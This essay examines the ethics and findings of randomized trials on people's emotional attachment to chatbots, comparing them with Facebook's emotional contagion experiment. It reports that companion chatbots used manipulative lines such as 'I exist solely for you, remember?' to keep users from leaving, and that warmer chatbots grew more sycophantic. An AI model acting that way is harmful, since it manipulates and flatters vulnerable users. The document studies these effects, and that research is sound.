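# The ethics of randomized experiments on people's emotional relationships with chatbots

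## What are these experiments, and what basic rules protect people in research?

Between April and June 2025, about 2,000 British adults spent four weeks talking to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. Researchers randomly assigned each person's chatbot one of five levels of warmth, with tones ranging from cold and formal to openly eager for friendship. Every Friday, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week."

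Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) reported that trial in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. It is one of several experiments in which researchers alter a chatbot's behavior and test whether this changes how lonely, attached or dependent its users become. The experiments involve companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Companies build some apps, such as Replika, for this purpose. General assistants such as ChatGPT also count when people use them this way, which seems to be more common. Before the trial, a third of the British participants said they had turned to AI for company or emotional support in the past year, mostly to general assistants.

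These experiments are ethically difficult because a trial can show that a warmer chatbot makes people more attached only by making some participants more attached than they would otherwise have been. Drug trials also expose people to possible harm, but they have decades of established practice on consent, review and when to stop. Researchers who experiment on people's feelings toward a chatbot have to work out which of those practices apply.

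### Why researchers assign people by lot

It is hard to tell from surveys how chatbots affect people, because people choose whether to use them. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026), in *The User-In-Context Framework*, note that loneliness is correlated with stronger emotional connection to chatbots and more trust in them. A survey would show this correlation whether chatbots make people lonelier or lonely people turn to chatbots for company. There is some reason to expect the second explanation, since De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, points out that people attach themselves more readily to objects and celebrities when those close to them fail to provide security.

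In a randomized experiment, a computer chooses each participant's chatbot by chance, so the choice doesn't depend on who the participant is. The warm group and the cold group therefore start out alike on average in loneliness, age and temperament, and also in traits nobody measured. If the groups differ at the end by more than chance would explain, the chatbot caused the difference. Kirk and colleagues had roughly 400 people on each of their five settings, which keeps the chance differences fairly small.

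Random assignment supports causal conclusions only about what was assigned at random. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but let them talk for as long as they liked beyond a daily target of five minutes. Daily averages ranged from about one minute to nearly 28. The heavy users ended up lonelier, but the trial cannot show whether long conversations caused the loneliness or were a symptom of it. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can compare the effects of different chatbots but not the effects of using one with using none. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the study, and if some of the rest left because of the chatbot they were assigned, the remaining groups may no longer be comparable.

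Researchers and companies use random assignment in three different settings. In academic trials, participants are volunteers who know they are in a study. Kirk and colleagues, most of whom work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), recruited theirs through the online platform Prolific and paid them £12 an hour.

In other trials, a university works with the company whose product is under study. Fang and colleagues come from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Participants signed in to ChatGPT accounts that the team had already set to the right version, and OpenAI staff removed personal details from the conversations before passing them to MIT. The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), lists the questions the team registered in advance as a precaution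 against choosing outcomes after seeing the data.

Companies also run their own randomized experiments. In an A/B test, a company shows some users one version of a product and the rest another, then compares the results. The statistical methods are the same as in a university trial, but the users came to use the product and may never learn that a second version existed.

### What researchers vary and what they measure

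Warmth is the most obvious thing to vary. Kirk and colleagues manipulated what they call relationship-seeking behavior, which is conduct that invites a bond, such as claimed feelings, humor, self-disclosure and signs of personal interest in the user. They used a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal activity while it processed text. Adding the full vector made the chatbot friendlier, subtracting it made the chatbot more distant, and using it at half strength gave the settings in between. Written instructions can produce a similar effect, but users can often undo it by asking the chatbot to behave differently. When the researchers tried this, the vector's effect was much harder to undo.

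Fang and colleagues used written instructions to give ChatGPT's voice mode two personalities, one "delightful, spirited, and captivating" and the other "formal, composed, and efficient". Another group of participants could only type.

Experiments can also vary the chatbot's memory and the topic of conversation. In the British trial, half the participants used a chatbot with access to summaries of their earlier conversations, and half used one that started fresh each day. Half discussed their emotional lives, while the others debated UK policy. Fang and colleagues sent some participants a personal prompt each day, such as one about what they were most grateful for, and others prompts about things like household waste.

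De Freitas describes an audit of five major companion platforms which found that chatbots on all of them used emotionally manipulative tactics when users tried to leave. Examples include the line "I exist solely for you, remember?" and a chatbot describing grabbing the user's wrist. In an experiment with members of the general public, these tactics kept people talking for longer. A researcher or company can turn such replies on for one group and off for another as easily as they can change a chatbot's voice.

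Researchers measure the outcomes of these experiments mostly with questionnaires. The first four rows below come from Fang and colleagues and the last from Kirk and colleagues.

| Outcome | Form of the measure | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 8 items, scored 1 to 4 | "I feel isolated from others." |
| Socializing | 6 items, scored 0 to 5 | Number of friends seen or heard from in the past week |
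| Emotional dependence | 5 items, scored 1 to 5 | "Honestly, I always need the chatbot to be available." |
| Problematic use | 11 items, scored 1 to 5 | "I progressively spend more time on the chatbot." |
| Separation distress | 1 item, scored 0 to 100 | Sadness that the week's conversations are over |

Emotional dependence here means feeling that one needs the chatbot and being distressed without it. The five items come from a scale that psychologists wrote to measure dependence on other people, with the chatbot substituted for the other person. A high score is not a clinical diagnosis. Fang and colleagues first measured dependence after a week of use, because people cannot depend on a chatbot they have not yet used. The baseline therefore includes any dependence that formed during that week, so comparing the baseline with the final measurement will miss it.

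Separation distress means sadness or upset when the conversations end or access disappears. In attachment theory, which studies the bonds people form with those who make them feel safe, the term also covers grief and longing for the lost figure. The single Friday item measures the mild end of this at best, since someone might agree with it just as they would after finishing a good television series. Kirk and colleagues seem to have seen the problem with relying on self-reports, because they added a test of behavior. At the end of the month, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either leave at once or spend some of their own time saying goodbye.

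### The Belmont principles

American rules for research on people rest on the Belmont Report (1979), written by a national commission that a 1974 act of Congress created. The report cites doctors' experiments on prisoners in Nazi concentration camps and the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers observed the course of syphilis in poor rural Black men and withheld effective treatment so as not to interrupt the project. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) says that the report's three principles are still the basis of its regulations.

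Respect for persons requires researchers to let people decide for themselves, with adequate information, and to protect those who are less able to decide. In practice this means informed consent. The commission also warned that an inducement most people could easily resist may unduly influence someone especially vulnerable. A month of friendly conversation might be such an inducement for a person with very little company, even apart from the money.

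Beneficence requires researchers to avoid harm, including psychological harm, and to maximize possible benefits and minimize possible harms. In practice, they must weigh the risks against the benefits before a study begins. The commission thought risky research could still be acceptable, because avoiding harm requires learning what is harmful, and that may expose people to some risk. Anyone who defends deliberately giving participants a chatbot that is more likely to make them attached will need a similar argument.

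Justice concerns who carries the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. Researchers should not pick people merely because they are easy to reach or manipulate. They therefore need a reason to recruit lonely people in particular for a chatbot trial. They may well have one, since lonely people are among those most likely to use chatbots.

### Ethics boards, the Common Rule and consent

An ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, is a committee that must approve research on people before it starts. The main federal regulation is the Common Rule, published in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations as *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017). It applies to research that federal agencies conduct, support or regulate, so much of the research that private companies fund themselves falls outside it.

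The regulation requires a board to have at least five members, including a scientist, someone whose main concerns lie outside science, and someone with no tie to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest must stay out of the review. The board can approve a study, require changes or refuse it, and the institution's officials cannot overrule a refusal. To approve a study, the board must find that the researchers have minimized the risks and that those risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and knowledge. It also checks that the selection of participants is fair, that the consent process and privacy protections are adequate and, where appropriate, that someone will monitor the data for safety. It can later suspend a study that causes unexpected serious harm.

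Under the Common Rule, review boards should not count the long-range effects of applying a study's findings as a risk of the research. This instruction matters more for chatbot experiments than it might elsewhere. For example, a trial might identify the degree of warmth that makes people most attached, and a company might use the result to build a chatbot that is harder to leave. The board is supposed to disregard that possibility and consider only what happens to the participants.

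How far these rules apply depends on two definitions. Research means a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge." A trial intended for publication easily fits, but it is less clear whether a product test that only helps a company choose between two versions does. An intervention includes changing someone's surroundings for the purposes of a study, so altering a chatbot's warmth should qualify.

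The other definition is minimal risk. A study is minimal risk if the expected harm or discomfort is neither more likely nor more severe than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. A single experienced reviewer may be able to approve such a study in place of the full board, and the board gains some freedom to waive parts of consent. The classification therefore matters, and whether a month with a friendly chatbot counts as minimal risk is open to dispute.

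Researchers must obtain informed consent before the study begins, using language the participant understands and allowing enough time to think. They must explain that the study is research, what it is for, how long it lasts and what will happen. They must also describe the foreseeable risks and discomforts, which in a chatbot trial would presumably include feeling sad when it ends, along with any expected benefits and any better alternatives. Participants must be told how far their records will stay confidential, what may happen to their data later, whom to contact with questions, and that they can refuse or leave at any time without penalty. Where appropriate, researchers also explain when they might remove someone from the study, and promise to share new findings that could change a participant's mind about staying.

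These rules may soon loosen. In September, Gill (2026) reported in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* that HHS had given notice of a forthcoming rule that would redefine undue influence on vulnerable participants.

Other countries have their own committees. The Oxford Internet Institute's Departmental Research Ethics Committee approved the British trial, and the UK AI Security Institute also reviewed it internally. WCG, an outside American board, approved the trial by OpenAI and MIT.

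Both trials had an ethics board's approval and the participants' consent. These protections do not settle how much people should know before they agree to an experiment designed to measure how attached they become. They also do not settle who should have the power to refuse or change such an experiment, particularly when the company running it also sells the chatbot. Another open question is how sad or dependent a participant may become before someone ends their part in the trial, or the trial itself.

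## What did Facebook's emotional contagion experiment do, and what did the dispute over it settle?

Unlike the two chatbot trials, Facebook's "emotional contagion" experiment had neither an ethics board's approval nor its participants' consent in the usual sense. For a week in January 2012, the company altered what 689,003 users saw to find out whether this would change the emotions they expressed. Hardly anyone outside the project knew until the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published the results in June 2014. The argument that followed is the closest precedent for the one about chatbots, but it settled less than people might expect from its fame.

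### How the experiment worked

Facebook's News Feed is the page where users see what their friends have posted. Friends usually post more than anyone can read, so a ranking program picks which posts to show. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) used that program to hide emotional posts. Adam Kramer worked at Facebook, Jeffrey Hancock was a professor at Cornell University, and Jamie Guillory was a graduate student there at the time of the study.

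Facebook's experiment tested two competing predictions. If emotions are contagious, people who see fewer cheerful posts should become less cheerful. But some researchers suspected that other people's happiness makes us feel worse by comparison, in which case seeing fewer cheerful posts should make people feel better.

A word-counting program called LIWC labeled a post positive if it contained at least one positive word and negative if it contained at least one negative word. In one experiment, Facebook withheld some positive posts from users' feeds, and in a parallel experiment it withheld some negative ones. Each time a user loaded the feed, every post of the relevant kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being withheld, depending on the user's account number. Withheld posts stayed on the friend's page and might reappear in the feed the next time the user looked. Facebook did not withhold private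 messages.

Hiding emotional posts also shortens the feed, so each experiment needed its own comparison group, whose members had a similar share of posts hidden at random. About 47% of posts contained a positive word and 22% a negative one. Hiding a tenth of the positive posts therefore removed about 4.7% of a user's feed, and the matching comparison user lost 4.7% of all posts. For a tenth of the negative posts, the figure was about 2.2%.

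About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted something that week. The researchers ran the same word counter over their 3 million posts, without reading them, and calculated what percentage of each person's words were positive and what percentage were negative.

| Posts withheld | Change in positive words | Change in negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | down 0.1 percentage points (d = 0.02) | up 0.04 points (d = 0.001) |
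| Negative | up 0.06 points (d = 0.008) | down 0.07 points (d = 0.02) |

The d in the table is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread among individuals. Psychologists usually call 0.2 a small effect, and the largest effect here is a tenth of that. The people who posted wrote about 200 words each during the week, so a drop of 0.1 percentage points means about one fewer positive word for every five people. Users who were shown fewer positive posts also wrote 3.3% fewer words than their comparison group, which may have interested Facebook more than the change in tone.

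These results favor contagion over comparison, but they measure only the words users wrote, because nobody asked the users how they felt. Grohol, a critic quoted in *Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood Manipulation Experiment*, pointed out that LIWC finds a positive word in "I am not happy." The same program chose which posts to hide and scored what users wrote, so such errors affect both the selection of posts and the measurement of the outcome. An average this small could also conceal a stronger reaction in a few people, such as users who were already depressed. So we can't tell from these results whether the experiment hurt anyone.

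Defending the study by saying that its effects were too small to matter contradicts what the researchers themselves argued. They wrote that even an effect of d = 0.001 would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook in early 2013, and that the link between emotion and physical health made the findings important for public health.

### Who reviewed it

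Kramer and colleagues addressed consent in one sentence. They wrote that the work was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy, which everyone agrees to when opening an account, "constituting informed consent for this research."

Cornell's ethics board did not approve the experiment. Facebook had conducted it for internal purposes, so the board decided that the project fell outside Cornell's program for protecting research participants. The university defended this decision in a statement, which TagTeam's *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* reproduces. Cornell said that Hancock and Guillory had not collected data or had access to user data, and that their work was limited to "initial discussions," analyzing the results and helping to write the paper.

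Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for PNAS, had a slightly different understanding. She told *The Atlantic*, in remarks quoted by Retraction Watch, that the authors had reported Cornell's approval of a "pre-existing dataset" in their revision letter. Ethics boards review the use of existing data less strictly because analyzing it does nothing further to the people it came from. But the published paper lists all three authors as having designed the research. If the two academics helped to design the experiment before Facebook ran it, the data were "pre-existing" only because the board heard about the project late. Alternatively, the "initial discussions" may have been brief, and the authorship note may have overstated the academics' role. The public statements don't establish which is true.

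In July 2014 the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, published *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, a warning to readers that stopped short of retraction. He wrote that under the Common Rule, informed consent and a chance to opt out are best practice in most instances, and that PNAS policy is to follow the rule. He added that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow it, and that the rule did not stop the authors from using Facebook's data, so the editors had thought it appropriate to publish. But he called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with the principles of consent and opting out.

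Retraction Watch understandably found the notice hard to parse. Verma named a standard and acknowledged that the study might not have met it, but did not retract the paper or change its findings. The journal printed a correction on the same page, but it only changed Guillory's affiliation to Cornell.

### The case against

James Grimmelmann, a law professor then at the University of Maryland, became one of the study's main critics. In *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users* (2015), he argued that scientific experiments on users without consent or institutional oversight raise serious ethical and legal concerns.

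He objects to relying on the terms of service because they gave users no opportunity to opt out of the experiment. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Informed Consent in Social Media Research* (2014) adds that people who click "Agree" on blanket terms learn nothing about a study's purpose, length or risks, all of which the Common Rule requires researchers to explain. According to AcaWiki's summary of Grimmelmann's article, Facebook also included minors without telling their parents and failed to debrief anyone, so most participants never found out that they had taken part.

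Grimmelmann also objected to the way Facebook and Cornell had divided the work. The Common Rule did not apply to Facebook because it is a private company and used its own money. Cornell had an ethics board, but its part of the project escaped review because its researchers did not alter users' feeds themselves. As a result, no independent board reviewed the whole project. Grimmelmann calls this "IRB laundering." If this is acceptable, any university researcher can avoid an ethics board by finding a company to carry out the part that affects people.

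This seems to me the more serious of his two complaints, no matter who ran the experiment, because it concerns every future collaboration and not just one set of terms.

 The trial by OpenAI and MIT, which had both consent and outside review, shows that a collaboration can avoid the problem.

Grimmelmann wanted the Common Rule to cover corporate research on social media users, with review boards inside the companies. He also thought the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could treat undisclosed experiments as a deceptive trade practice. MediaPost reported that he and a colleague, Henry, wrote to Maryland's attorney general, arguing that Facebook had violated a 2002 state law requiring researchers to obtain informed consent. They also named the dating site OkCupid, which had deliberately misinformed users about their compatibility with potential dates.

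### The case for

Michelle Meyer, a bioethics researcher, thought much of the outrage rested on a mistake, which she named the A/B illusion in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (Meyer, 2015). People object when a company randomly gives half its users A and half B, even though they would have accepted the company giving everyone A, or everyone B, without a test. Nobody in the test receives anything worse than what the company could have imposed on everyone, and users don't give consent in either case.

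This argument has some force in Facebook's case. The company was already filtering the feed, and nobody knew how the filter affected people's moods. If cheerful posts had made users miserable by comparison, the ordinary feed would have been harming them every day, and an experiment was a good way to find out. Facebook could have changed the filter for everyone without asking, and probably few people would have noticed.

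In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants to test whether people react this way. Each participant read about a decision-maker who adopted policy A, adopted policy B, or ran a randomized experiment comparing them, and rated the decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate).

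In one story, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety precautions that prevent infections, and can print the precautions on doctors' badges or put up posters in treatment rooms. On average, participants rated the badges 3.93 and the posters 4.35, but they rated an experiment comparing the two only 2.74. The same pattern appeared in stories about genetic testing, retirement plans, self-driving cars and several other subjects, but not in one about basic income. Healthcare workers reacted much as the public did.

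Meyer and colleagues also looked at the reasons people gave in four of the studies. About 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about an untested policy. Neither kind of story mentioned consent.

### Do people really object to experiments?

In *Experimentation Aversion*, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) soon challenged the statistics. They asked readers to imagine an experiment that gives people a dessert containing either dairy or peanuts. If 30% of people cannot have dairy and a different 30% cannot have peanuts, 30% would object to each dessert but 60% would object to the experiment, even if none of them had anything against experiments. A fair test therefore compares each person's rating of the experiment with their rating of whichever policy they like less.

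Each of Meyer's participants had rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues estimated this comparison by pairing ratings from different people. In the seven stories they reanalyzed, the experiments averaged 3.48 and the less-liked policy 3.44, so the aversion disappeared. They thought the two remaining stories had design flaws. They argued that people objected to the Facebook and OkCupid experiments because those included treatments that were objectionable on their own.

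Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, answered by having 1,955 people rate all three options. In four of the five stories, all but the one about self-driving cars, participants on average rated the experiment below their own less-preferred policy. Across all five, 24% of participants objected to the experiment but to neither policy. The aversion exists but is far from universal, since 44% ranked the experiment as the worst option and 37% ranked it as the best.

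Later results are also mixed. In *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, Mažar (2023) reported that, with two colleagues at Aarhus University, they had repeated one original study and run six variations on it. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the exact repetition had reproduced the aversion perfectly. They argued that the variations changed too many details at once to show which change had made the difference.

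For *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, Vogt, Heck and colleagues surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 members of the public during the COVID-19 pandemic. Depending on the scenario, between 28% and 57% rated an experiment comparing two treatments below both of them, while 6% to 35% rated it above both. Respondents showed little aversion to trials of new COVID-19 drugs and vaccines, perhaps because nobody believed doctors already knew what worked. People might be similarly tolerant of experiments on chatbots, whose effects are also uncertain, but none of these studies tested this.

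People may call an experiment inappropriate and still choose it. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, asked Germans about two ways of encouraging low-income households to replace old refrigerators. Only 39% picked an experiment as the morally most appropriate option. In another group of 500 people, whose choices could determine what happened to 200 real households, 72% chose the experiment. They were choosing for other people, though, and some stood to earn money by later predicting the results. We can't infer from their choices how they would feel about being in an experiment themselves.

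The research supports Meyer's claim that some people hold experiments to a stricter standard than untested policies, but it gives less support to the claim that this explains the anger at Facebook. None of the nine topics in the 2019 studies involved secretly trying to change someone's emotions, and Meyer and colleagues say that some objections to A/B tests are consistent. Someone who would object if Facebook hid friends' happy news from everyone can consistently object to a test that hides it from some people.

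### What changed, and what never did

Facebook developed an internal review process for its research. Jackman and Kanerva, who both worked for Facebook, described it in their 2016 paper *Evolving the IRB*, which the Future of Privacy Forum called the first public disclosure of the process. They argued that existing ethical guidelines do not always address the considerations industry researchers face, and that companies should develop practices suited to their own circumstances while taking account of the values in law and ethics.

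Such a process can catch a bad idea before it reaches users, which is more than most companies had offered publicly. But it is self-regulation, so the company decides whether to include an outside member and whether managers can overrule a refusal, and it can change those rules later.

The outcry may also have made companies more secretive. *Emotional Contagion*, a section of the digital research textbook *Bit by Bit*, reports the worry that companies kept running such experiments but stopped talking about them. This is difficult to check because the evidence would be unpublished experiments. Still, companies have a clear incentive to keep their results private, since Facebook attracted criticism by publishing and would have avoided it by staying quiet.

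Researchers who work with platforms have taken different approaches to consent. Meta, Facebook's parent company, let independent academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram users around the 2020 US election. According to *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026), the experiments tested the effects of feed ranking, reshared posts and like-minded sources. The researchers asked users to take part, so large experiments on a social network can evidently be run with consent.

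*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), by contrast, reports an experiment on 1% of the users of a platform called TipTop, who did not know they were in it. They had accepted random assignment in the terms and conditions when they created their accounts, which is essentially the justification Kramer and colleagues gave. The paper presents the users' ignorance as an advantage, because people who know about a study may behave differently, and those who agree to join may be unusual. This is a real scientific benefit, so researchers will keep being tempted to skip consent.

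Cornell's reasoning is also still in use. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability* describes a test of COVID-19 vaccination ads on Meta's A/B testing platform in six countries. The University of Texas at Austin's ethics board declared the research exempt, and the researchers did not seek consent, because only Meta could see data about individuals. Ads encouraging vaccination are a much gentler intervention than hiding friends' posts, but the same argument would apply equally well to a more harmful experiment, because it depends on who sees the data.

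Eight years after the Facebook study appeared, the Hastings Center's *Clicking ‘Accept’ Is Not Informed Consent* criticized the lack of standards or regulations to close this gap. The dispute made many researchers more aware of the problem, but *Outer Limits* (2026) cites a recent unauthorized experiment that posted comments on a Reddit forum without disclosing that AI had written them.

### How far the comparison with chatbots goes

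Like Facebook's experiment, experiments on chatbot relationships aim to change people's emotions, or at least to find out whether a product does so. In both cases, the people affected usually cannot tell which version they were assigned. A Facebook user had no way to notice which posts were missing, and someone talking to an unusually warm chatbot cannot see the colder one that another person got.

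Meyer's argument also applies to A/B tests that companies run on their existing chatbot users. A company has to give its chatbot some degree of warmth, and no setting is obviously neutral. If it picks one by intuition and gives it to everyone, millions of people may get the more harmful version and nobody will find out. But the argument justifies a test only if both versions would be acceptable without one. It might justify comparing two ordinary conversational styles, but not testing a chatbot that makes users feel guilty for saying goodbye, because a company shouldn't give that to everyone either.

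Hiding posts from a Facebook feed is quite different from making a chatbot warmer. Facebook hid posts that users' friends had written for a general audience. Kramer and colleagues emphasized that such posts are not directed at anyone in particular, and that users were only failing to "overhear" a friend's emotion. A chatbot responds to one person about what that person has just confided, so researchers who make it warmer change how the other party to the conversation treats the participant. The nearest equivalent at Facebook would have been rewriting friends' private messages to sound more affectionate, but the company did not alter private messages.

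Facebook's experiment also lasted only a week, while the British chatbot trial lasted four. A bond can grow over a month of regular conversation, and some people come to love their chatbots. Facebook's users got their normal feeds back when the experiment ended, but participants in a chatbot trial may lose their companion. The tiny effects in the Facebook study are therefore poor evidence that chatbot experiments are safe.

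Academic chatbot trials are better than Facebook's experiment in one respect, because their participants volunteer. But recruiting volunteers also makes Meyer's defense of Facebook weaker when applied to these trials. Facebook's users would have had a filtered feed whether or not anyone ran an experiment. Most of the British participants had not recently used AI for company or support, and many might never have spent a month talking to a friendly chatbot if researchers had not paid them. The researchers therefore cannot say that they only tested what those people would have received anyway.

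## What have randomized trials of chatbot relationships done, and what did they find?

In most randomized trials so far, a few weeks of daily conversation with a chatbot made little difference to how lonely people were. The largest trial, by Kirk and colleagues, also found that people became more attached to a warm chatbot than to a cold one, even though the warm one had no measurable effect on their wellbeing. Some other findings are less certain, and the team from MIT and OpenAI no longer reports the differences between chatbots that it emphasized when it first published its results.

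### How a steering vector sets a chatbot's warmth

Kirk and colleagues wanted to vary a chatbot's relationship-seeking behavior by known amounts, much as a drug trial compares doses. They used Llama-3.1-70B, a language model that Meta lets people download and modify. Like other language models, it turns text into long lists of numbers and recalculates them in a series of layers before picking the next word. Their steering vector alters those numbers partway through.

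The researchers first used AI models to generate nearly 16,000 training examples. Each contained a user message, a reply that invited a bond and a reply that avoided one. They then trained a vector to make the first reply more likely when added at the model's 31st layer, and the second more likely when subtracted there.

In the trial, the researchers added λv to the model's normal activity at that layer, where v is the vector and λ is the dose. They set λ to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, which gave five levels of warmth. At zero, participants got the ordinary model.

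To check that the doses worked, the researchers had 297 people rate conversations at different settings. Warmth ratings rose roughly linearly with λ, and the chatbot stayed about as coherent. Settings of 1.5 and −1.5 lowered the model's scores on standard tests more, so the researchers left them out of the trial. Written instructions gave less control than λ. One unit of λ raised the score on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking by 2.39 points, while an equivalent change in written instructions raised it by 1.83 points for Claude and 0.78 for GPT-4o.

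The vector also increased sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. The trial used a narrower range, but its warmer chatbots were probably also more sycophantic. So some of the attachment that Kirk and colleagues attribute to warmth may be a response to flattery.

### What warmth did to attachment

Of the 2,028 British adults who entered the month-long trial, 1,996 had at least one conversation with the chatbot and 1,820 reached the final session. People dropped out at similar rates at every level of warmth, so dropout is unlikely to explain the results. Kirk and colleagues mainly compared the two warm settings with the two cold ones, leaving out the ordinary model because users could easily get it to change its style.

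The table shows how much higher people with warm chatbots scored than people with cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| Separation distress | +6.04 |
| Feeling that the chatbot understood them | +10.34 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.71 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend and not a tool | +14.48 |
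| Belief that AI is actually conscious | +4.93 |

Most of these shifts were modest. Average scores for separation distress, feeling understood and reliance were all between about 42 and 50, so even people with cold chatbots tended to report some sadness when the week's conversations ended. A warm chatbot raised separation distress by about 6 points.

Attachment and the wish for future AI companionship peaked at a moderate level of warmth (λ = 0.5) and were lower at full strength, perhaps because people were put off when the chatbot overdid its displays of emotion. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that the typical 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as their own chatbot at λ = 0.28. The setting that produced the most attachment was therefore only somewhat warmer than an ordinary commercial chatbot.

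Over the month, the warm chatbots' lead over the cold ones in participants' ratings of how engaging they were fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. Separation distress rose by an average of 1.92 points a week across all settings, and slightly faster with warm chatbots. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern that psychologists associate with addiction. They used it to calculate a number needed to harm (how many people must use a warm chatbot for one more of them to show the pattern). But most of the rise in distress came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may have more to do with the study ending than with a bond that deepened all month.

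A second trial tested whether one conversation was enough to produce these effects. Another 1,506 people talked to the chatbot in a single session and answered further questions after a month without it. By then, the chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect on their interest in AI companionship or their belief that AI is conscious. This suggests that repeated contact matters, although Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other.

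Participants who discussed their emotional lives scored 8.61 points higher on reliance and 7.50 points higher on interest in future AI companionship than those who debated policy. Participants noticed when the chatbot remembered them, but its memory had no significant effect on most outcomes. They rated warm chatbots 13.2 points more personalized than cold ones even when the chatbots had no memory.

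Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, describe a smaller trial by Chandra and colleagues, with 149 participants, that also found growing attachment. For five weeks, the researchers asked 89 participants to have social and emotional conversations with a general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Copilot for at least ten minutes a day, while the other 60 used AI and the internet as usual. The first group became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it, so evidence that a chatbot increases attachment is not enough to show that it increases emotional dependence.

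### Whether talking to a chatbot makes people less lonely

Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connection before and after the month. They combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. Warm and cold chatbots produced practically the same results. The difference in emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations (the usual measure of how much individuals differ). The difference in social health was 0.04, which chance could easily explain. Psychologists normally call a difference of 0.2 small, and the trial was big enough to rule out an average effect of even that size.

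The warm chatbots lifted people's mood right after a conversation by 2.53 points more than the cold ones, but the benefit shrank over the month. Participants who discussed their feelings ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. This may be because debating policy helped people. Compared with the people who had only one session, the policy group improved and the emotional group stayed about the same, though this comparison again wasn't randomized.

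Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either texting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. They paid participants $20 an hour, gave weekly bonuses to those who did their task on more days, and checked screenshots to confirm that participants had done it. Among the 155 people who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the task had affected their relationships.

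This trial provides much weaker evidence of no effect than the British one. With fewer than 80 people in each group, it would probably have missed any effect much smaller than half a standard deviation. Its results are compatible with Replika having done people moderate good or moderate harm.

The groups did differ for a time in their desire for social contact. After one week and again after two, the Replika group averaged about 1.95 on a five-point scale, compared with roughly 1.5 for the word-game group, but the difference was gone by the end of the third week. Guingrich and Graziano interpret the higher scores as a wish to connect with other people. However, the scale consists of statements such as "I want or need company right now," which someone who has become lonelier would also agree with.

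Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends, and mostly thought the effects were helpful. The trial did not randomize how humanlike the chatbot seemed, so this is only a correlation. Guingrich and Graziano also classed 31 Replika users as more psychologically vulnerable, based on their loneliness, self-esteem, mental health and similar traits. These people did not report larger effects than the other 47, but with such small groups the trial could have missed a difference.

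Four weeks after the trial, 22% of respondents in the Replika group said they had kept using it, compared with 62% of respondents in the word-game group who said they had kept playing. Replika was less habit-forming than Wordle, at least among people who took it up because researchers told them to.

Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, used a tougher comparison for the chatbot. They recruited 296 students in their first semester of university, when many have just left their friends and family. Every day for two weeks, the students texted a chatbot called Sam, texted another, randomly chosen first-year student, or wrote one sentence about their day. The researchers had designed Sam to act as an ideal supportive friend who listens, validates feelings and checks in.

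Only the students who texted another student became less lonely, according to *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), a press release from the University of British Columbia, where the lead researchers work. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts the reduction at around nine percent. Texting Sam, the chatbot, reduced loneliness no more than writing one sentence a day in a journal. Students did report less negative mood after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal, so the chatbot seems to have soothed them for a while without making them less lonely.

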